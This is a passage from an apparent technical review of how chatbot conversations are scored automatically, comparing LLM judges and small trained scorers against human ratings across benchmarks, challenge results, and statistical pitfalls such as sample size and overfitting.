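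Agreement with human raters also varies by dimension in other studies. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), GPT-4o's scores for conversations on emotionally and ethically sensitive subjects correlated with the average of three raters at 0.65 for empathy and 0.34 for ethical guidance. Agreement on empathy was very poor in StoryMI, so a judge's performance on a dimension does not carry over from one kind of conversation to another. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which covers conversations with programming assistants, reports a weighted kappa of 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence, although the 2023 results might lead one to expect higher agreement on coherence.

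Model judges do better when the question leaves less to interpretation. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), people wrote a list of specific requirements for each spoken dialogue, and six models checked the replies against the lists. The models' kappa with human graders ranged from 0.77 to 0.87. In *ToolTurns* (2026), the judge's kappa was 0.68 for whether an assistant had completed its task and 0.53 for five aspects of dialogue quality.

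The correlation can also be low when the judge and people mostly agree. *ES-MemEval* (2026) compares a judge with people on 30 emotional-support dialogues, using two versions of a chatbot. For one version, the Spearman correlation was only 0.20, even though the judge and people gave exactly the same rating 87% of the time. People gave nearly every conversation a high rating, so the few disagreements determined the ranking. For the other version, exact agreement was lower (70%) but the correlation was higher (0.61).

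### Where agreement is high throughout

In some recent studies, the judge's scores correlate strongly with human ratings on every quality it scores. *MultiTalk* (2026) reports Spearman correlations of 0.85 to 0.89 between Gemma 4 31B and human raters for three groups of qualities in spoken conversations with several participants. But the 100 rated samples came from only five systems, so the correlations may come partly from telling good systems from bad ones, as can happen with metrics on the FED dataset.

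*Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) compares six judges with 12 people on 37 conversations. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini both reached a kappa of 0.68, slightly above the people's agreement with one another (0.65), while GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini scored between 0.57 and 0.60. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) found that, on single replies, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with two people about as well as the two agreed with each other. That is a modest standard, since the two people's ratings correlated at 0.44 on average. The test also used only 20 dialogues.

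A judge can correlate with people's average score more strongly than people correlate with one another and still be no better than a person. If three raters' scores correlate at 0.49 with one another, a fourth, equally good person would correlate with their average at 0.49 / √((1 + 2 × 0.49) / 3) = 0.60. A judge that reached 0.60 would seem to surpass people but would only match one. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) makes this criticism of tests that use pooled human labels, and compares judges with a matched human baseline instead. It covers strong recent models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5), but on summaries of code and descriptions of code changes rather than conversations.

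Other evidence on strong judges also comes from related tasks. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and then Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same whole spoken conversations. They agreed about 90% of the time on one yes-or-no question, whether a speaker who was avoiding a request finally granted it. The verdict on this question therefore depends little on which of the two models gives it, but people might still disagree with both, since models from one company may share mistakes. The best available judges are largely untested against human ratings of likability or topic depth in small talk.

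### Repeatable, but not necessarily right

Unlike a small scorer, a language model can give a different answer each time. The variation depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. According to earlier work that *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites, judges repeat their verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0 and as little as 70% of the time at 1. In a test on single exchanges, *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) found that the standard deviation of five repeated scores grew from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1. The average of the five ranked the exchanges about equally well at either setting, so averaging repeated scores largely makes up for the randomness. A low temperature is better when each conversation is scored only once. Lin and Chen saw the average correlation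 on two sets of single replies fall from 0.38 to 0.33 when they let Claude choose its words with some randomness.

Averaging repeated scores does not correct errors that a judge makes every time. *LLM Judges as Raters*, a study of essay scoring, found that one scoring run was reliable enough for nine of twelve judges, and two runs were enough for the other three. But each judge was too strict or too lenient in its own way, and averaging more runs made its scores more precise without removing that bias. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports the same pattern for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, whose comparisons often followed human judgments while their absolute scores did not. Both models also recorded far fewer safety problems than people did.

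A constant offset like this doesn't change correlations, but it matters when someone compares scores from two judges or sets a pass mark.

*Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lists other known problems: judges prefer their own writing, use only a narrow range of scores, rate too generously, and change their scores with the wording of the prompt. The evidence on self-preference in StoryMI is mixed. Meng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 Nano did not inflate the scores of its own conversations, because it scored them lower than GLM-5 did on five of six dimensions. But GLM-5 also scored most of the stronger models higher than GPT-5 Nano did, and GPT-5 Nano ranked its own conversations first, while GLM-5 ranked Phi-4's first.

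Using several judges should reduce such quirks if the judges have different ones, but the gain can be small. *CultureConverse* (2026) tested 11 judges and all 165 groups of three on multi-turn conversations. The best group had a slightly smaller average error than GPT-5 Mini alone, but its scores were less often within one point of the human scores.

### A small scorer that learns from five judges

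MTDEval, a scorer by Tang and colleagues, learns from pairs of conversations, as FineD-Eval does, but uses language models to decide which conversation in each pair is better. Five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) compared about 11,000 pairs on ten dimensions and overall, choosing A, B or "fair" each time.

The scorer itself is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that turns a conversation into a list of numbers, followed by a small network that turns the list into a quality score *f*. Training changes only the small network. The model assumes that the true quality of a conversation varies around *f* with a standard deviation σ, so the probability that B is better than A is

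P = Φ((*f*(B) − *f*(A)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1 and scores that differ by 1, P = Φ(0.71) = 0.76.

Each judge also has two reliability values, the probability that it chooses B when B is really better and the probability that it chooses A when A is. Suppose both are 0.8 for three judges, of whom two choose B and one chooses A. If B is better, the probability of these votes is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. If A is better, it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The likelihood of the votes is then

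0.128 × 0.76 + 0.032 × 0.24 = 0.105.

Training adjusts the scorer and the reliability values together to make the votes on all pairs as likely as possible. A judge that often disagrees with the others gets a lower reliability value and has less influence. The method does not use "fair" votes.

The calculation handles the quirks of single judges well, but it treats the judges' errors as independent. If all five favor long answers, it counts their agreement as strong evidence that the longer conversation is better, and MTDEval learns the same preference.

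The test of MTDEval used 600 conversations about everyday life, which five specialists in language processing had rated. The last column shows how often each judge picked the conversation that people preferred, leaving out ties.

| Judge | Pearson | Spearman | Right choice in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.44 | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.46 | 80% |
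| MTDEval | 0.66 | 0.52 | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted | 0.62 | 0.40 | 69% |

GPT-4o has the highest Pearson correlation and MTDEval the highest Spearman correlation. The large gap between the two measures suggests that a few very poor conversations account for much of the Pearson figures, as in the five-conversation example. On MT-Bench, which has harder requests, MTDEval's Spearman correlation was 0.55 against 0.71 for GPT-4o, so the small scorer doesn't always match its teachers.

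Accuracy on a single dimension can be misleading. On personalization, MTDEval chose correctly in 76% of pairs and GPT-4o in 63%, but Llama 3 8B, which got only 32% right on relevance, reached 75%. Most personalization pairs probably had the same correct answer, so a model that gave that answer nearly every time would do well.

### Prompted judges against small scorers

The table compares the main methods on overall impression. The figures for GPT-4 and ChatGPT are Pearson correlations, and the rest are Spearman correlations.

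| Method | Training for the task | FED dataset | DSTC9-Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FED metric | None | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| FineD-Eval ensemble | Constructed pairs | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| LLM-Eval with Claude 1.3 | None | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| ChatGPT | None | 0.72 | Not reported |
| GPT-4 | None | 0.74 | Not reported |

On the FED dataset, prompted judges from 2023 score higher than the best small scorer, but with 125 conversations, chance could explain part of the margin. On DSTC9-Interactive, a harder benchmark that neither approach has solved, the best small scorer beats LLM-Eval, and the prompted model that Svikhnushina and Pu tested beats both, at 0.27.

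Small scorers are much cheaper to run. MTDEval needs 0.10 seconds per conversation on two ordinary graphics cards, while other open-source judges of similar size need between 0.23 and 2.32 seconds. It computes its score in one pass, whereas most of the others write out an answer word by word. Tang and colleagues first had to pay for five strong judges to compare 11,000 pairs, so MTDEval saves money only with heavy use. FineD-Eval is smaller still, with about 125 million parameters in each copy of RoBERTa-base, and its training needed no paid judgments.

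A prompted judge is easier to change than FineD-Eval. Scoring humour or empathy as well takes one more line in the prompt, while FineD-Eval would need a new strategy for making pairs and a new training run. A prompted judge can also handle conversations that are too long for RoBERTa.

The small scorer has an advantage for tracking a chatbot over months because its weights stay fixed, so the same conversation always gets the same score. A company that offers a judge online can update or withdraw it at any time. A chatbot's average score could then rise simply because the new version of the judge is more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* includes instability between versions among the faults it audits.

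## Testing on conversations with newer chatbots

The chatbots in the FED dataset, DSTC9-Interactive and Persona-Eval are much weaker than the ones people use now. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, argue that a good result on such conversations is a poor guide to how well a metric would judge newer ones. Weak chatbots make mistakes that are easy to spot, and researchers wrote the rating questions with those mistakes in mind.

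In one FED conversation, a speaker mentions chatting with clients online, the other asks what kind of service this is, and Mitsuku replies "Is there only one?" GPT-4 gave the reply 5 out of 5 for fluency and 2 for relevance. When Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B answered the same message, each got 5 for both. Almost any current chatbot would score the same, so fluency and relevance scores no longer help rank good chatbots.

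The Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC), the series of contests behind DSTC9-Interactive, updated its test data gradually. Its tenth edition, in 2021, tested metrics on single replies from eight chatbots, the strongest of which was GPT-3. The eleventh, in 2023, added conversations with ChatGPT and included 4,839 ratings of single turns but only 277 of whole conversations. The winning entry combined trained scorers with prompts to GPT-3.5. Mendonça and colleagues surveyed seven evaluation methods based on language models, and the winning entry was the only one whose developers had used this newer test data.

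Mendonça and colleagues also ran a small test on 100 conversations from SODA, a collection in which GPT-3.5 wrote the lines of both speakers. Three experts from their lab found no fluency problem in any of the conversations but called 12 of them incoherent. GPT-4, given the same instructions, caught 2 of the 12 and wrongly flagged 4 others. In one it missed, a speaker plans to move back to their home country and then promises the other speaker that the two will still live in the same region. The experts gave this conversation 2 out of 5 overall, and GPT-4 gave it 5.

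GPT-4's overall scores correlated with the experts' at 0.38, compared with 0.71 for LLM-Eval on the FED dataset. Part of this gap arises because most SODA conversations are good, and small differences in quality are harder to rank than large ones. But GPT-4 also missed ten of twelve incoherent conversations, which this doesn't explain. Much stronger judges have appeared since.

### Two newer benchmarks

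*Soda-Eval*, by the same three researchers, turns SODA into a large benchmark. GPT-4 assessed more than 120,000 replies in 10,000 conversations, naming any faults, explaining them and giving each reply a score from 1 to 5. This cost about 13 cents per conversation. GPT-4 found no fault in 75% of the replies. The most common faults were incoherence (7%) and a lack of engagement (6.5%), mostly in replies such as "ok" or "sure".

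People who checked samples of these assessments accepted 86% of GPT-4's decisions about faults on average, though they agreed with one another only modestly (a kappa of 0.36). GPT-4's overall scores for these replies correlated with the average of five people's scores at 0.73, about as well as individual raters' scores did (0.75).

Small models can learn from GPT-4's assessments, but it is less clear that they become better judges. Training on *Soda-Eval* raised the correlation between GPT-4's scores and those of Phi-3-mini, a small open model, from 0.30 to 0.59. On single replies from the FED dataset, the same training raised Phi-3-mini's correlation with human ratings only from 0.45 to 0.49 and lowered Llama 3 8B's from 0.50 to 0.45. The models may mainly have learned to imitate GPT-4, or the FED chatbots may make different mistakes from GPT-3.5.

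*Soda-Eval* covers single replies, in English, from one model. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) builds a benchmark of whole conversations in Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. Each of two language models played the user, following a description of a scene, a personality and a mood, and eight open chatbots replied. Combining 400 scenes, two user models, six languages and eight chatbots gave 38,400 conversations. The researchers removed those in which the simulated user had failed, for example by starting to act as the chatbot, leaving 35,927.

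GPT-4.1 checked every conversation for eight kinds of fault, such as repetition, a lack of empathy and false statements, and rated it overall. The researchers used the results to choose 100 conversations per language with a balanced mix of faults and overall scores. This avoids SODA's shortage of bad conversations. Ten annotators with a background in linguistics then looked for the same eight faults and gave their own overall ratings.

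The judges in this test included GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, and o3's overall ratings agreed best with people's. All the judges recognised the absence of a fault about as well as the annotators did, but they were much worse at finding faults. Even the best judges had F1 scores below 0.4 for detecting a lack of empathy and a lack of common sense, but they came close to the annotators on repetition, false statements and unintelligible replies.

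These results may somewhat overstate how well the judges perform, because the chosen conversations over-represent faults that GPT-4.1 could detect. But simulated users rarely complain when the chatbot goes wrong, so the judges lack a clue that real users would often give them.

### The 2025 challenge

The twelfth DSTC tested metrics on real people's conversations with recent assistants. Undergraduates chatted with an assistant for roughly 15 turns and then filled in a survey about it (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*). For the newer conversations, the organisers assigned the assistant and one of six topics at random. The topics included handing in homework late, finding an apartment, something that was bothering the student, and something silly.

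Entrants received 185 conversations for development. Some were from early 2023, with ChatGPT, GPT-3 and BlenderBot 3, and the others were from early 2024, with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Mixtral. The test set had 120 conversations from late 2024, with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama 3 70B and models from Mistral and Cohere. These conversations average about 5,100 words (the average number of turns times the average words per turn), about 45 times the length of a FED conversation.

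The metrics had to predict nine qualities and an overall rating. Entrants could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, because the organisers wanted efficient methods that did not rely on prompting the largest commercial models. The track also had a separate task on detecting unsafe replies. Eleven teams registered for the track, but only two entered the scoring task.

The organisers' baseline was a single prompt to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, though Team 1 calls the model Llama 3.1 in its paper. The prompt tells the model to act as an impartial evaluator, ignore the user's messages and rate the chatbot from 1 to 5 on every dimension, with a one-line question for each. Team 1, from the telecommunications company Orange and Aix-Marseille University, submitted four systems, and its official result comes from prompted models. Team 2 prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and described what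 each score level meant.

The table shows the Spearman correlations with the students' ratings.

| Dimension | What the students rated | Baseline | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Whether it had genuine empathy | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Trust | Whether it seemed trustworthy | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Skill | Whether it seemed skilled | −0.10 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| Talent | Whether it seemed talented | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
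| Capability | Whether it seemed capable | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Relevance | Whether its replies addressed the request | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Non-repetition | How repetitive it was | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Proactivity | Whether it moved the chat along different topics | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Curiosity | How much it tried to get to know the student | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Overall | How the conversation was | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
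| Average size, ignoring signs (official) | | 0.168 | 0.150 | 0.136 |
| Average with signs | | 0.122 | 0.060 | 0.090 |

The baseline won, mostly because of its results on relevance and non-repetition. All three methods did reasonably well on the overall rating but badly on empathy and skill. Neither team entered FineD-Eval, and none of its three dimensions is on the list, so the challenge does not show how FineD-Eval would do on such conversations.

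### Scores that run backwards

The official ranking averages the absolute values of the ten correlations, so −0.22 counts as much as 0.22, and a metric that gave the worst conversations the highest scores on every dimension could get a perfect 1. Mendonça and colleagues explain that some entrants may have scored a dimension in the opposite direction, for instance by giving high scores for repetition rather than for avoiding it. But entrants could have found and fixed such a reversal with the development data.

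Random scores also get credit under this rule. With 120 conversations, their correlations average 0, but the absolute values of those correlations average about 0.07, nearly half of the winning 0.168.

Averaging the correlations with their signs kept leaves the baseline first but swaps the two teams. The order remains uncertain because the three averages differ by at most about 0.06. Each correlation has a standard error of about 0.09, so an average of ten has a standard error of at least 0.03, and more if the dimensions overlap.

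A single correlation has to reach about 0.18 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only 10 of the 30 do, including Team 1's −0.22 for skill. The organisers write that most of the correlations were significant, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The threshold would be higher for any dimension that some students left unrated.

### Why the correlations were so low

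Each conversation has at most one rating per dimension, and all 120 test conversations came from six students. If some students rate more generously than others, some of the differences between ratings have nothing to do with the conversations. Subtracting each student's average rating would remove this problem. As with Persona-Eval, having one rater per conversation also lowers the noise ceiling, but that alone could explain an average of 0.12 only if the ratings were almost pure noise.

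The baseline prompt and the student survey also defined some qualities differently. In the survey, proactivity meant moving the conversation along different topics, while in the prompt it meant anticipating the user's needs. Curiosity meant trying to get to know the student in the survey, but exploring the topic further in the prompt. The prompt defined skill and talent in almost the same words, so Llama effectively scored the same quality twice. Its scores for the two correlated with the students' ratings at −0.10 and 0.10, a difference that suggests how noisy the table is.

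All the automatic metrics gave the Mistral model high scores compared with the other chatbots, while the students ranked it significantly lower. The organisers think this is probably why correlations fell so much between the development and test data. Misplacing a single chatbot can greatly lower the correlation. For example, if people rank six chatbots from A (best) to F (worst), a metric might put F first but leave the other five in the right order. The squared rank differences are then 25 for F and 1 for each of the others, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 30 / (6 × 35) = 0.14.

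The overview does not explain why the metrics gave Mistral high scores. A cautious developer would also test each metric without the Mistral conversations and look at how Mistral's replies differ from the others.

### How the Orange team's systems overfitted

Elizabeth and colleagues, of Team 1, report that only 54 of the 185 development conversations had ratings on all ten dimensions, and most had four or five. Fewer than a third had an overall rating. The team trained on half of the conversations and validated on the other half, which left about 60 validation ratings for a typical dimension and about 30 for the overall rating.

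The team built four systems:

- The prompting system used three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each dimension, the team tried different models, prompts and ways of showing the conversation (in full, in part or as a summary) and kept the combination that did best in validation.
- The regression system was the set of ModernBERT scorers described earlier.
- The classification system turned each conversation into a list of numbers with a smaller encoder and sorted it into one of nine classes, from 0 to 8.
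- The hybrid system used either regression or prompting for each dimension, depending largely on which had done better in validation.

| System | Validation, ignoring signs | Test, ignoring signs | Test, with signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Regression | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Classification | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Hybrid | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Baseline | | 0.17 | 0.12 |

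The four systems score equally well on the official measure, which ignores the signs of the correlations. When the signs are kept, regression does about as well as the baseline and classification is useless. Elizabeth and colleagues report that the classifiers beat the baseline on six dimensions, but on two of these, empathy (−0.17) and relevance (−0.28), the classifiers' scores correlated negatively with the human ratings.

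The rating scales are a likely cause of the drop from validation to test. In the development data, ratings for relevance, non-repetition, proactivity and curiosity officially ran from 0 to 100, but most were between 6 and 10. Perhaps some students rated on a scale up to 10 and others on a scale up to 100, and nobody converted the numbers. In that case, 9 out of 10 would count as worse than 40 out of 100.

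A model could then get a high correlation just by recognising which group a conversation came from, which would be easy if the groups contained different chatbots. If 70% of the ratings were on the short scale and all of those were lower than the rest, sorting the conversations into the two groups would give a Spearman correlation of 0.79. With 80% on the short scale, it would be 0.69. The regression system's validation correlations for these four dimensions were between 0.68 and 0.79.

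The other results fit this explanation well. The regression system's correlations on the remaining six dimensions averaged only 0.10 in validation. The prompting system, which saw at most three rated examples per prompt, had correlations between −0.02 and 0.19 on the four suspicious dimensions. On the test data, where those four dimensions had a consistent scale of 1 to 10, the regression system's correlations fell to between −0.10 and 0.14. Its average on the other six rose to 0.18, so it does not seem to have overfitted there.

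The extra training data may have made matters worse. Elizabeth and colleagues added the FED dataset and 119 conversations from the ninth DSTC, using their judgment to match the old questions to the new dimensions. For example, they used likability ratings for empathy and topic depth ratings for talent. They also converted the old ratings to the new scales, so a 2 on a scale from 1 to 3 became 50 out of 100. A model trained on this mixture would learn to score a mediocre conversation with Mitsuku 50 for relevance and an excellent one with ChatGPT perhaps 9.

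The prompting system overfitted in a more ordinary way. If someone tries 20 useless, unrelated configurations on 60 conversations, the best one will reach a correlation of about 0.24 on average by chance. The team's configurations were not useless or unrelated, but choosing the best one for each dimension still inflates the validation results. The prompting system's correlation fell from 0.38 in validation to 0.01 in the test for trust, and from 0.33 to −0.22 for skill. The hybrid system chose between methods on the same validation data, so it inherited both problems.

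### Benchmarks from 2026

Several conversation benchmarks from 2026 use a language model to judge qualities such as empathy and naturalness. In *Enjoy Your Talk*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) had 17 models talk to simulated users and scored each turn for empathy, fit with the user's personality and humanlike style. In *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) scored private chats in Chinese on ten dimensions. Five, such as concision and rhythm, apply to single turns, and the other five, such as keeping facts straight and taking the initiative, apply to the whole conversation.

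Two other benchmarks have a narrower scope. *EmplifAI* (2026) covers short Japanese conversations about medical worries and rates seven qualities, including empathy and the sense of security a reply gives. *NC-Bench* (2026) checks basic conversational skills, such as repeating or rephrasing something when the user asks. The table compares how the researchers checked their judges against people, and includes two benchmarks covered earlier.

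| Benchmark | Human check | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Five people, 59 turns from 10 conversations | Spearman 0.73 for empathy, 0.55 for humanlike style, 0.45 for fit with personality |
| Song and colleagues | None | |
| *EmplifAI* | Crowdworkers, 100 conversations | Moderate or strong for most chatbots, but not for GPT |
| *NC-Bench* | One person, 60 replies | Kappa 0.90 for pass or fail |
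| Meng and colleagues | Two experts, 120 conversations | Spearman 0.04 to 0.50, depending on the dimension |
| *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* | Three raters | Best for empathy and respectful tone |

Agreement is highest for *NC-Bench*, where the judge only has to recognise what kind of reply the chatbot gave. This is encouraging for checks with clear answers, but it is little evidence of how well a judge can rate empathy or depth over a whole conversation.

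Gong and colleagues' figures for agreement between the judge and the annotators are probably too high, because the annotators could see the judge's scores while they rated. The researchers acknowledge this and plan a study of 200 conversations. Even with this bias, the judge agreed with the annotators less than they agreed with one another on all three dimensions. It also gave higher scores than they did, and the gap on empathy nearly tripled between the early and late turns of a conversation.

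Gong and colleagues also replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with DeepSeek V4 Pro for 46 conversations. Empathy scores fell by an average of 11 points out of 100. The researchers conclude that the new judge is stricter but leaves the ranking of the chatbots intact, though their own figures make an unchanged ranking doubtful. In one of the two groups of simulated users, the change ranged from a 61-point drop for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a 10-point gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the main results for that group, 15 of the 17 chatbots were within about 8 points of one another on empathy. The changes are noisy, with only about four conversations per chatbot, but they are too uneven to be a constant offset.

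Song and colleagues warn that their scores are not definitive labels of what people prefer. Their strongest system, which they trained, passed every item on the judge's checklist in 39% of valid conversations, compared with 32% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Without human ratings, we don't know whether people would notice the difference.

In *EmplifAI*, the judge gave the GPT model between 4.97 and 5 out of 5 on every quality, while the crowdworkers gave it less than 5. The judge's scores correlated well with the crowdworkers' for most of the weaker chatbots, but not for GPT. As in StoryMI, the judge's near-perfect scores probably varied too little to correlate with the crowdworkers', and this will happen more often as chatbots improve.

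A simple count sometimes captures what a judge misses. In StoryMI, judges and experts hardly agreed on empathy. The experts gave their highest empathy ratings, 4.97 and 4.95 out of 5, to the two models whose simulated therapists asked mostly open questions (92% and 95% of their questions), and gave lower ratings to models that rarely asked them. The comparison covers only six models, but the link is plausible because open questions are central to motivational interviewing.

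## Using the scores to compare or improve a chatbot

A developer can use a metric to pick out individual conversations, to compare two versions of a chatbot, or to train a chatbot to score higher. A metric that is good enough for one use may be useless for another.

| Use | What has to hold | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking single conversations | The scores order one chatbot's conversations roughly as people would | Correlation with human ratings within that chatbot |
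| Comparing two versions on average | Errors average out and don't favour either version | Enough conversations, and a human-rated sample from each version |
| Training a chatbot | High scores still go to good conversations once the chatbot has learned what raises them | Human ratings of the trained chatbot |

Ranking single conversations requires the highest correlation with human ratings, because errors don't average out as they do over many conversations. A much weaker metric can be enough to compare versions of a chatbot, as the results for whole chatbots on DSTC9-Interactive suggest.

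### How many conversations a comparison takes

Suppose a metric scores conversations from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.20 within each version, and the developer wants to detect a difference of 0.05 between the averages of versions A and B. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the sample size. When different people talk to each version, it becomes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20² + 0.20²) / 0.05² = 7.84 × 0.08 / 0.0025 ≈ 251 conversations per version.

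The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the true difference is 0.05, four out of five such tests will find it. The smallest difference the test can detect with 80% power is 0.08 with 100 conversations per version and 0.025 with 1,000.

The developer needs fewer conversations if both versions talk to the same simulated users. If the two scores for the same user correlate at 0.5, the variance of the difference halves, and about 125 conversations per version are enough. However, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn in *MIRRORBENCH* that language models playing users tend to be wordy and too cooperative, so a version that does better with them may not do better with people.

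Several conversations with the same person give less information than the same number with different people. If each person has five conversations, and scores from the same person correlate at 0.3, the required number of conversations grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, to about 550 per version. Miller found that accounting for grouping of this kind tripled the standard error on one popular reading test.

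Testing each score separately also makes false alarms more likely. If two versions are equally good and the developer tests coherence, likability and topic depth, the risk of at least one false alarm is up to 14%. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that corrects for this. In a public comparison of several models, a third of the differences between models ranked next to each other were not significant after the correction.

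### A reliable difference that people may not notice

Suppose chatbot B averages 0.60 and chatbot A averages 0.55 over 250 conversations each. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.015 to 0.085, so B very probably scores higher. But 0.05 is only a quarter of a standard deviation, and the expected gain in human ratings is smaller. If the gain carries over as the correlation between scores and human ratings for single conversations implies, it is 0.25 standard deviations times that correlation.

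| Correlation with human ratings | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Pairs in which people rate B's conversation higher | Human-rated conversations per version to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.16 | 55% | about 600 |
| 0.23 | 0.06 | 52% | about 4,700 |

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) reports standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.3 for ratings of whole conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. With that spread, a gain of 0.06 standard deviations is less than a tenth of a point. For comparison, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters scored 0.22 points higher than its 90-million-parameter version when people rated how much they would like to talk to each for longer.

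This conversion is rough. The real gain could be larger, because averages sometimes track quality more closely than single scores do. It could also be negative, or zero if B scores higher only because of something people don't care about.

A judge can make different errors on two systems, and then more data only makes the wrong answer look more certain. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models mark two models' answers to biology questions as right or wrong. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, marked Qwen 2.5's answers much more accurately than Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's marks put it 11.5 points behind, with a confidence interval of 6.3 to 16.5 points. The high scores that automatic metrics gave the Mistral model in the 2025 challenge may be a similar case.

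A human-rated sample from each version can correct such errors. One method that Fiedler tested starts from the human average in the sample and adjusts it by the difference between the metric's average over all conversations and its average over the sample. In its simplest form,

corrected score = human average in the sample + metric average overall − metric average in the sample.

Suppose the metric's overall average is 0.55 for A and 0.60 for B. People rate 50 conversations with B at 0.50 on average, and the metric gives the same 50 an average of 0.62. B's corrected score is 0.50 + 0.60 − 0.62 = 0.48. If people rate 50 conversations with A at 0.49 on average and the metric gives them 0.54, A's corrected score is 0.49 + 0.55 − 0.54 = 0.50. B now trails by 0.02 instead of leading by 0.05, although with so few ratings the corrected difference is uncertain by roughly 0.08 either way.

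On the biology questions, the method ranked the models correctly but estimated the gap at about 14 points instead of 4.8. When the judge is accurate enough, correcting for its errors can give a more precise estimate than human ratings alone, according to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

Whether people notice a difference between chatbots also depends on how researchers ask. Smith and colleagues compared a chatbot with a copy that had no minimum reply length. When people saw conversations with both side by side, 77% preferred the version with longer replies. When people rated one chatbot at a time, that version won only 58% of simulated comparisons. Most users see only one version, so separate ratings are closer to their experience.

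### Reading a profile of scores

The sub-metrics have no common scale, so a developer should compare each score with its usual range before comparing it with the others. Here are invented averages for a new version and for a reference set of earlier conversations.

| Sub-metric | New version | Reference average | Reference standard deviation | Distance from reference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
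| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.20 | +0.5 |
| Likability | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Topic depth | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.10 | −0.5 |

Likability is exactly average, though lower than coherence. The chatbot's weakness is topic depth. High coherence with low depth suggests that its replies fit the user's messages but add little, like those of the chatbot that talked about kebabs.

The next step is to read the twenty or so conversations with the lowest depth scores, because low scores can have several causes. The chatbot may give short answers or restate what the user has just said. The users may also have little to say, which can affect the scores because FineD-Eval's sub-metrics cover both sides of the conversation. A developer should therefore assign users to chatbot versions at random, since one version could otherwise score higher on depth just because its users were more talkative.

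### Checking that the right score moves

A developer can test a metric on a new chatbot in an afternoon, without human ratings, by altering about 100 of the chatbot's conversations and using the metric to score the original and altered versions of each.

| Change | Expected result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the turns | Coherence falls clearly, and more than the other scores | Coherence hardly changes, or all scores fall equally |
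| Repeat an earlier utterance later on | Topic depth falls, and perhaps coherence a little | Any score rises |
| Lengthen every reply by restating the user's message | No score rises, and depth may fall | Depth or the combined score rises |

A developer can test a change by counting, for each score, how many of the 100 conversations score lower after it. If the change had no effect, the count would be about 50, and 61 or more is unlikely to be chance. The count should include every fall, however small, which the published tests with damaged conversations did not do. An LLM judge should also score some unaltered conversations twice, to show how much its scores vary on the same text.

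Shuffling all the turns is an easy test for FineD-Eval because it was trained on conversations shuffled this way. Shuffling only the chatbot's replies is a harder test. Repetition should be easy to detect in principle. Adding an exact copy of one utterance to a ten-utterance conversation brings the number of pairs to 55, and the copy's near-certain entailment raises the average by about 0.018. That alone would exclude the conversation from FineD-Eval's "deep" training group, where the limit was 0.01. The trained sub-metric may still not react to a single copy, but the check would show whether it does.

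Lengthening the replies is probably the most useful of the three checks, because a chatbot can easily raise its scores by writing longer replies. The added text can push the end of a conversation past RoBERTa's input limit, so a developer should keep the altered conversations short enough to fit.

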